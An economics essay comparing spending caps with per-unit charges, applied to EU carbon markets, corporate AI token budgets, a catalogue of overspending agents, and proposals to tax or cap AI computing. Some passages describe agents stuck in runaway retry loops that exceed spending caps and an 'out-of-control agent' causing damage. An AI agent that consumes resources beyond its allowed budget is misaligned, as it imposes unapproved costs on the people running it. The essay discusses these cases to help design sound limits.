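By 2026 the complaint had changed from low prices to unstable ones. Industriemagazin's *EU-Emissionshandel* (2026) reports that national leaders asked in March for a review to make the carbon price less volatile. The European Commission then proposed that the reserve stop cancelling permits and keep them as a buffer. EUROMETAL's *The EU has reached a provisional agreement on changes to the ETS* (2026) reports that in October, governments and the European Parliament provisionally agreed to keep cancellation but raise its threshold from 400 million to 700 million permits.

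The Commission made its wider proposal in July. According to A&O Shearman's *The Revision Of The EU Emissions Trading System* (2026), a law firm's summary, the cap would fall by 3.7% of a fixed baseline each year from 2031 to 2035 and by 1.7% from 2036 to 2040, compared with 4.3% now. The reserve would take in 12% of the surplus each year instead of 24%. Companies would also keep free permits for longer and could use international carbon credits from 2036, according to CNA's *EU reforms carbon market under pressure from industry* (2026). In November, Euronews' *EU climate ambitions under threat as carbon market reform is softened* (2026) reported that the EU was weakening the reform, which put its 2040 climate target at risk.

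A second EU market, for buildings and road transport, is due to open in 2028 with a reserve triggered by price. If the price passes €45 a tonne in 2020 money, the reserve can release 40 million extra permits, twice the number in the original rules, according to The Brussels Times' *EU reshapes carbon market rules with stricter controls ahead of 2028 launch* (2026). This safeguard is weaker than California's price ceiling because the extra supply is limited, so the price could still rise well past €45.

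The EU tightened its main cap while permits were cheap and has moved to loosen it now that they cost more. Firms that expect this pattern to continue will treat the cap partly as a range of prices politicians will accept.

### Firms that have to guess the price

Weitzman was concerned with what the regulator doesn't know, while Aldy and Armitage looked at what firms don't know. A firm deciding whether to build a wind farm or refit a factory can look up the rate if it faces a tax, but under a cap it has to guess what permits will cost for years to come, and it can't undo the investment if it guesses wrong.

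Their 2020 paper gives an example in which all firms have the same costs, but half expect a high permit price and half a low one. The first half invests too much and the second too little. Total emissions are the same as under a tax, but the cuts cost more, because the last cuts the first group makes are more expensive than the cuts the second group didn't make. In a simulation of US carbon pricing, with price swings like those of the EU market between 2008 and 2018, this uncertainty raised the cost of a given cut by a median of 21%.

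There is some direct evidence of such errors. In California's market for low-carbon fuel credits, on days with several trades, the highest price was on average over 20% above the lowest. The 2022 paper cites an earlier finding that more than half of the power-generating units in the US sulphur dioxide market failed to minimise their costs at some point in the market's first phase. Poor management could explain this as well as poor forecasting, so the finding doesn't show how much of the extra cost a tax would have saved. The simulation compares an uncertain permit price with a tax path that firms know perfectly for the whole period, but Canadian firms had no such certainty.

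Aldy and Armitage's result would also apply to a group of agents with tradable budgets if each had to commit to an amount of work before it knew the price. If the agents' demand shocks were unrelated and their price guesses were typically off by $2 per million tokens, as much as the shocks themselves, the errors would cancel the whole gain from trading. Agents rarely have to commit this way, because the software can show them the current price at every turn and they can stop at any turn. The company that runs them may still have to guess future prices, for instance when it decides whether to buy its own servers.

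Aldy and Armitage note another difference between taxes and caps, and it applies directly to agents. Requiring more renewable power reduces emissions under a tax but not under a binding cap, because other emitters use the permits that power stations no longer need. Similarly, if a company installs software that stops retry loops, but its agents share a binding pool of tokens, other agents will use the tokens saved. Total use falls only if the company also shrinks the pool, or if it uses a penalty instead of a cap.

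### Units that do different amounts of harm

Because every tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm, regulators can add up tonnes and let firms trade them one for one. Aldy and Armitage assume this in their model and note that local pollutants would need a different one. Markets in tokens lack this advantage, and proposals to trade computing power like carbon permits have to account for units that do different amounts of harm.

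The US market in sulphur dioxide permits ignored such differences. The gas does most harm where many people breathe it, but firms traded permits ton for ton across the country. Ron Chan and colleagues estimated in 2018 that trading had shifted emissions from power stations west of the Mississippi to eastern ones with more people nearby. They put the added health damage in 2002 at $2.4 billion compared with no trading, and the savings in compliance costs at about $210 million compared with a uniform standard. The programme as a whole still brought large health benefits by cutting emissions. If a company let agents trade tokens freely, tokens could likewise move from harmless work to risky work, and the company could not tell from its token totals.

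### Which harms from AI use accumulate

An agent's load on a server ends when the server has answered its requests, so it works like a pollutant that doesn't accumulate. The carbon dioxide from generating the agent's electricity does accumulate, but one agent adds so little that the harm per unit is constant, which suits a charge. Power stations in the EU already have to buy permits for their emissions, so the electricity price includes a charge for carbon. A second charge on tokens for the same emissions would count the harm twice, to the extent that the permit price reflects it.

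Work that people have to check can also pile up. Suppose an agent's changes to a program do harm each week until someone reviews them, and marginal harm rises slowly, by 0.25 for each million tokens' worth of unreviewed work. With new demand shocks every week, no discounting and limits set in advance, Newell and Pizer's persistence factor is 1/(1 − k²), where k is the share of the backlog that remains a week later.

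| Share of the backlog reviewed each week | Persistence factor | Penalty's advantage per week ($) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.0 | 1.50 |
| 50% | 1.3 | 1.33 |
| 25% | 2.3 | 0.86 |
| 10% | 5.3 | −0.63 |

The penalty is no longer better than the cap when reviewers clear less than about 13% of the backlog each week. A principal short of reviewers therefore has more reason to cap the agent's output than one with plenty, even if each change is equally risky.

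If an agent publishes a customer's private data, nobody can reliably take it back. When harm never fades, the persistence factor has no upper limit unless the principal discounts the future. The usual argument for pricing stock pollutants also assumes that the stock is already large. Newell and Pizer found that this argument may fail when the stock is less than about 20 times annual additions. For carbon, the ratio was 34. A company that started using agents last month has almost no backlog of unreviewed work, so one busy week could double it.

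Shocks to agents' demand can also be temporary or lasting. A bug that is hard to fix raises demand this week but has little bearing on next week's. A new tool that makes agents useful for more jobs raises demand permanently, and staff may take it up over months, as firms slowly adopt the technologies in Karp and Traeger's model. A principal can tell the two kinds of shock apart by checking whether weeks of unusually high use tend to follow one another. If they do, and the harm accumulates, the case for a penalty is weaker than it appears from the slopes for a single week.

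## Limits on AI use in companies and in policy proposals

Companies had a lasting demand shock in 2025 and 2026, as their staff moved from chatbots to agents. Mint reported in June 2026 that clients of Ramp, a corporate credit card provider, were spending 13 times as much on AI as a year earlier. The top 1% of clients by spending paid about $7,450 per employee per month, while the median client paid $11. Uber had used up its annual AI budget in four months. Companies that had urged staff to use more AI began to set limits, and most of the limits in the news are caps.

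### How companies limit spending

Uber now limits each employee to $1,500 a month per coding tool. Mark Gurman reported in *Apple lowers internal AI usage budgets in move to reduce spending* (Bloomberg, November 2026) that Tesla had set a limit of $200 a week and that Apple had cut the daily limit for some engineers from $300 to $200. Apple may lower that limit to $100 and may allow some teams outside engineering only $25 a day. Employees who need more can ask senior leaders for an exemption. Gurman did not name his sources for the Apple figures, and Apple declined to comment.

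The consulting firm Accenture chose something closer to a price. Since 1 October 2026 it has paid centrally for $29 of Claude use per employee per month, and anyone who wants more has to name a project or team that will pay for it. 404 Media obtained the internal memo that describes these rules, and Mint's *Accenture sets ₹2,700 per employee monthly limit on Claude AI usage* quotes it. People Matters' *Accenture caps employee spending on Claude at $29 a month* reports that some employees had been using $500 to $1,000 a month, and notes that 404 Media's report doesn't establish how widely the change affects Accenture's staff. Accenture also kept some direct control, since it can take away a licence even when a project is willing to pay.

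Some advertising agencies use caps to decide when a manager should look at an employee's work. Digiday's *The case for and against AI token capping* reports that the agency PMG has a limit of $50 a day. Staff who reach it more than once may get a larger budget or advice on using other models. At Brainlabs, employees who use up their allowance show their work to their department head, who raises the allowance if the work is good. Dept caps spending by team, so colleagues can use one person's unused tokens.

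### Why companies might prefer caps

Companies rarely use prices to divide resources internally, and Weitzman used this to argue against economists who thought prices had a built-in advantage. Weitzman wrote that the price system, as a way of dividing resources inside a firm, "does not itself pass the market test". Token budgets look like another example of companies choosing not to use internal prices, but companies could have several reasons for preferring budgets.

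One possible reason is that harm rises steeply once a company exceeds its budget. This is plausible for a small firm that could run out of cash, but less so for a large company. If 10,000 Apple engineers each spent $200 a day on AI for 250 working days, the total would be $500 million a year, less than 1% of Apple's operating expenses of $75.5 billion. Each extra dollar up to that total would do Apple about the same harm. Uber kept paying for tokens after its annual budget had run out, so exceeding the budget evidently did not cause a steep rise in harm.

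Even if the harm from total spending rises, separate limits for each employee may not be the best response, because light use by some employees partly offsets heavy use by others. By the earlier formula for agents with separate jobs, a penalty is better than quotas if b is greater than d[1 + (n − 1)ρ]. For 1,000 employees whose demand shocks have a correlation of 0.1, this means marginal harm must rise less than about a hundredth as fast as the marginal benefit of one employee's tokens falls. The correlation was probably high in 2026, since new tools reached everyone at about the same time. A high correlation could justify individual caps at a firm with a tight budget, but probably not at Apple.

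Doubt about the value of extra use is a better explanation. Some companies ranked their staff by AI use on internal leaderboards, and Meta gave its top users titles such as "Token Legend". Accenture reportedly told senior staff they had to use AI to be promoted. In a recording of a later Accenture meeting, which 404 Media obtained, a manager said non-engineers accounted for much of the firm's token use. According to ITPro's *What we’re seeing right now is just rapid escalation*, these employees were using AI for unnecessary tasks such as converting PDFs to slides.

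If each dollar of tokens costs the company a dollar, a cap is better than a penalty when worthless demand makes up more than half of the variance in demand. Worthless demand may well have exceeded that share while staff were competing to use the most tokens. But Meta and Amazon have since removed their leaderboards, which reduces worthless demand and weakens the case for a cap. Brainlabs deals with the problem more directly by having department heads judge what employees produced with their tokens.

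Poor metering only partly explains why companies cap AI use instead of charging for it. An Accenture executive told Fortune (2026) that many finance chiefs get the bill without knowing which staff or products ran it up. But a cap on each employee needs the same metering as a charge on each employee, so poor metering can only justify a cap on the whole account, which a provider can enforce without knowing who used what. Not knowing what the tokens achieved is a more serious problem, and Tom's Hardware reports that Accenture's managers complained about this too. Such a company can't estimate how fast the value of extra tokens falls, and Weitzman thought planners who are unsure of the slopes of the benefit and cost curves should lean towards setting a quantity.

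Caps are also simpler. A charge only affects employees who have a budget to pay it from and other uses for the money. Accenture's projects have budgets, and a consulting firm presumably records its costs by project already, so charging adds little administrative cost there. Elsewhere, a cap may be just a setting in the software. Fairness may be another reason to choose caps. Weitzman mentioned that some people consider equal shares of a scarce good fair, though others consider a uniform price fair.

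### Why these cases don't show that caps are better

The companies moved from loose limits, or none, to stricter ones, and either a penalty or a hard cap would have been an improvement. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an employee's tokens are worth 12 + θ − r dollars per million to the company before it pays for them, where θ is +2 or −2. The company pays $4 per million, but the employee ignores the bill.

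| Policy | Use on easy job (millions) | Use on hard job (millions) | Average net benefit ($) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 10 | 14 | 26 |
| Cap of 15 million | 10 | 14 | 26 |
| Cap of 8 million | 8 | 8 | 32 |
| Charge of $4 per million | 6 | 10 | 34 |
| First 3 million free, then $4 per million | 6 | 10 | 34 |

A company that introduced the cap of eight million tokens would gain $6 and might well conclude that caps work, although a charge would have gained it $8. Accenture's scheme resembles the last row. The small free allowance doesn't reduce the gain here because both jobs need more than three million tokens. If the differences in demand came entirely from staff trying to look busy, the cap would be better than the charge, at $32 against $30. Companies haven't published the data that would show which case applies to them.

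Some of the caps may have had little effect. Apple employees told Gurman that few workers used their full $300 a day, and he says the savings from the cut are unclear. Apple's old limit may therefore have been like the cap of 15 million, at least for most of its staff. Several of the other limits are not pure caps, since exemptions, project funding and managers' approval allow more use when there is a good case for it.

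News reports are also more likely to cover companies that have just changed their rules on AI use, so a company that quietly bills AI use to each department would probably not make the news. Gurman lists Microsoft among the firms that have tightened their allowances, while ITPro's *Apple set to cap employee AI use amid rising costs* reports that Microsoft told staff to avoid wasteful use but said it had no formal cap.

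### Sixty-three agents that overspent

Agents can overspend without any employee wanting them to. In *Token Budgets* (2026), Sajjad Khan, an independent researcher, catalogued such cases from GitHub, a website where programmers share code and report faults. He chose agent projects that at least 1,000 users had marked with a star and that had either a budget or token-limit option or a fault report mentioning runaway costs. He searched their fault reports for terms such as "infinite loop" and "runaway", and kept 110 of 167 candidates. He counts 63 of these as confirmed overruns that users reported. Most of the others are gaps that a project's own developers acknowledged or requests for budget features. A second person classified the cases independently and agreed with the first about 89% of the time.

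The catalogue can't show how often agents overspend, because Khan chose projects partly for having had the problem. It also leaves out commercial products whose code is private. The number of entries rose from 18 for 2023 to 52 for 2025, but the number of agent projects was growing too. As a check, Khan looked at 20 popular projects picked without cost-related search terms and found similar reports in 12. This suggests that the problem is common among projects, but not that it affects many runs.

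Most known losses are modest. The costliest case was about $2,150, and another user lost $235 in four days. By contrast, an unnamed company reportedly spent $500 million on Claude in a month after failing to set usage limits. Retry loops are the largest group, at 27 of the 110 entries, but the two people who classified the cases agreed only moderately about their causes.

Khan then reproduced one of the retry loops and tried to cap its spending at about half a cent. Three common toolkits limit the number of rounds an agent may take, and under these limits spending reached up to 1,395% of the cap. Programs that add up the cost after each call stopped the agent one call too late, as in Avilla's market survey. Khan's own program estimates the cost of each call beforehand and refuses any call that might push spending over the cap. It never overspent, but neither did a simple counter that used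 the same estimates with a single agent.

The counter was less reliable when several agents drew on one budget at the same time. Two agents could both check the balance before either spent from it, and a version of the counter that didn't prevent this overspent in all 30 runs. Locking the balance during each check eliminated the overspending. Khan's program prevents the mistake before the code runs, because code that tries to spend the same budget twice won't compile.

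Checking a call against a cap beforehand requires a high estimate of its cost. Khan's default sets aside four to six times the actual cost of a call and returns the difference afterwards. This matters little for a single agent with a $10 cap and two-cent calls, which would stop with no more than about 12 cents left. But a hundred agents making such calls at once under that cap would tie up $8 to $12, so the cap could block useful work before they had spent anything. The method also can't guarantee a limit on models that bill for hidden reasoning, because the agent's software can't determine in advance how long that reasoning will be.

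Khan found no case in which a limit had stopped an overrun before anyone paid for it, but people would rarely file a fault report about a limit that worked. His search terms would also tend to miss agents that a limit had cut off too early. The catalogue is good evidence that agents need some protection against loops, but it gives no estimate of how much useful work caps prevent.

### Permits for computing

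Public policy deals with harm outside the company and regulates developers or users of AI. Some proposals copy carbon markets. In *AI Cap-and-Trade*, Bornstein and Bedi (2026) propose tradable allowances for the computing that companies use to run their models. They exclude training because they fear a cap on it would damage research. They want to reduce emissions from electricity and help academics and small companies, who can't afford as much computing as the largest developers.

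The marginal harm from AI's carbon emissions is almost flat. Bornstein and Bedi estimate that OpenAI causes about 350 tons of carbon dioxide a day by answering prompts. That amounts to about 35,000 tons of carbon a year, or 0.0007% of the five billion tons a year in Newell and Pizer's figures. By Weitzman's rule, a charge would suit this harm better than a cap, unless lasting technology shocks reverse the result, as they can for carbon in general. The rule doesn't apply to small companies' computing costs, because these aren't a harm that rises with use. Allowances would help small companies only if small companies were more efficient than large ones, but Bornstein and Bedi report that Google has cut its emissions per prompt more than thirtyfold.

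In their mathematical model, a company weighs the cost of computing against the errors its models make, which fall as it performs more operations. Without regulation it performs (k/a)^(1/(k+1)) operations, where a is the cost of each and k describes how quickly errors fall. If allowances trade at a price of p per operation, it performs (k/(a + p))^(1/(k+1)). With k = 1 and p equal to a, use falls by 29%. The number of allowances doesn't appear in either formula, so a tax of p would have the same effect on use, and the model doesn't compare a cap with a tax.

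Bornstein and Bedi's method of distributing allowances also weakens the cap. Each company's allocation is the number of operations it performs, multiplied by a benchmark for energy per operation and an adjustment factor. A company that performs more operations therefore gets more allowances, and the total can grow. In practice this would regulate efficiency more than total use. They chose this design, with free allowances, partly to discourage companies from moving abroad. They accept that regulation can slow growth, but they think the right incentives can make companies more efficient, as they believe US limits on chip exports did for the Chinese developer DeepSeek. DeepSeek's success under a limit on chips doesn't show how it would have responded to a higher price.

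*What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, Christoph's article for the World Economic Forum, proposes that a regulator cap the total computing available for high-stakes training runs and issue tradable permits for it. Developers with weaker safeguards would need more permits for the same amount of computing, which works like the exchange rate between a payroll agent's tokens and those of a less risky agent.

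Christoph is concerned about misuse and other dangers from the most powerful systems, but he doesn't discuss how quickly these dangers increase. A cap on the total would make sense if danger rose steeply with the total, but the danger may depend more on the size of the largest run. If harm rises with the square of a run's size, one run of 100 units does ten times as much harm as ten runs of 10, though both use 100 units. Trading could then increase the danger by moving permits to the developer planning the largest run. The regulator could prevent this by requiring more permits per unit for larger runs.

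Christoph concedes that "compute is not harm" and that developers might split their runs to stay below the threshold. He replies that bank regulators face similar problems when they set risk-based capital requirements, and that imperfect pricing is better than none. This argument also supports a risk-weighted tax, and it doesn't explain why the total should be fixed.

### Taxes on tokens and computing

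Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, propose a tax on tokens at the point of sale. They worry that AI will reduce the taxes governments collect on wages, hold down living standards and make citizens less important to their governments. They also want countries that use AI without developing it to receive a share of the revenue. At their example rate of 10%, the tax on the run described earlier, which costs $4.20 in tokens, would be 42 cents.

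The token tax that Irwin and colleagues propose would not apply to most company agents, because it exempts tokens that one business sells to another. The tax is mainly meant to replace lost revenue, so the slope of marginal harm matters little in judging whether it is a good idea. A cap would raise no revenue unless the government sold the permits.

The tax would be difficult to collect because developers could report too few tokens, and companies that run models on their own machines might not report any. Irwin and colleagues would have cloud providers check the counts. If that failed, a developer would pay a standard rate for its kind of model, and an auditor could inspect the model as a last resort. They admit that the first two methods need more research, so for now the tax would depend on full inspections.

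They answer critics who fear that the tax would discourage innovation by saying that governments could exempt small firms and delay it until AI profits become very large. They expect the United States and China to resist, and suggest that groups of countries introduce the tax together. They also prefer a tax on tokens to one on operations, because under a tax on operations, a developer that halved the operations needed per token would pay half as much tax while its model displaced just as much work. If the harm is electricity use, however, a tax on operations has the advantage that it falls when a model becomes more efficient.

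In *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea* (2026), the economist Brian Albrecht argues against taxing computing itself. Computing is an input to other industries, as steel was in the industrial revolution, so a tax on it raises the cost of everything from drug discovery to weather forecasting. He cites a standard result in economics that governments should tax consumption rather than inputs. The business exemption largely avoids this problem, but Albrecht thinks a token tax with such an exemption is just an ordinary sales tax.

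That result concerns taxes for raising revenue. When an activity harms others, Albrecht accepts Pigou's principle that the tax should equal the harm, but he doubts that computing does net harm. Companies that use more of it may make chips cheaper for everyone and lead to inventions they don't profit from, in which case the right tax would be negative. This objection applies equally to taxes and permits, because a binding cap raises the cost of an input by its shadow price. Albrecht also warns about relocation, which is a risk under either policy.

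His other objection is that nobody can define taxable computing without either leaving loopholes or taxing every device with a processor. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, suggest fitting each tax to a particular harm, which can reduce this problem. For data centres, governments could tax electricity and water, which utilities already meter, though separating AI from other uses would still be hard. Faivre and Cen think such taxes could discourage harm, share AI's gains and costs more evenly, and pay for oversight, but are poorly suited to harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy.

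Each extra unit of electricity does roughly the same harm while a local grid has spare capacity, but the harm per unit rises steeply when it doesn't. Faivre and Cen point out that uncertain demand is also costly, because utilities have to build capacity that may never be needed and can pass the cost on to residents. Ohio therefore requires large data centres to pay for at least 85% of the capacity they contract for, for up to 12 years, whether or not they use it. A charge for each unit of electricity would leave demand free to vary, so Faivre and Cen mention a tax on reserved capacity to encourage steadier use.

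Faivre and Cen also address the objection that a government can't know the exact harm to charge for. They argue that it can set a low rate and still collect revenue. The running example supports a low rate even if the aim is to reduce harm. When harm rises slowly and θ is ±2, the right charge of $4 per million tokens gains $10 over no limit, and a charge of $2 gains $7.50. Critics also complain that companies will pay the tax and carry on. Faivre and Cen answer that a tax puts a price on an activity without banning it, which is a weakness but also an advantage if a ban would go too far.

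The programmer Brian Slesinsky proposed a small tax on each request to a language model, to discourage people from running models in loops. In *Notes on Potential Future AI Tax Policy*, written when GPT-4 was current, Zvi Mowshowitz replied that people would make fewer, longer requests and use more powerful models, and he considers more powerful models the greater danger. A charge per token avoids most of this problem.

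He also argued that a tax would come too late to stop an out-of-control agent, since the damage would be done before anyone collected the tax. A provider could deduct the charge from a prepaid balance before each request, but the balance would then act as a cap. He thought the charge would also have to be very high, because the cost of requests rarely limits such agents. In Weitzman's terms, this means that marginal benefit falls steeply, so a moderate charge would hardly reduce use.

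Mowshowitz preferred a tax on training runs that rises more than in proportion to their size, so that one run of 100 units would be taxed more than ten runs of 10. Such a tax implies that marginal harm increases with the size of a run. He also thought it would be easier to enforce, since large training runs are easier to find than individual requests and officials could ask whether a developer had paid the tax on a model already in use. He was open to an additional tax on using models if it was proportional to the computing involved.
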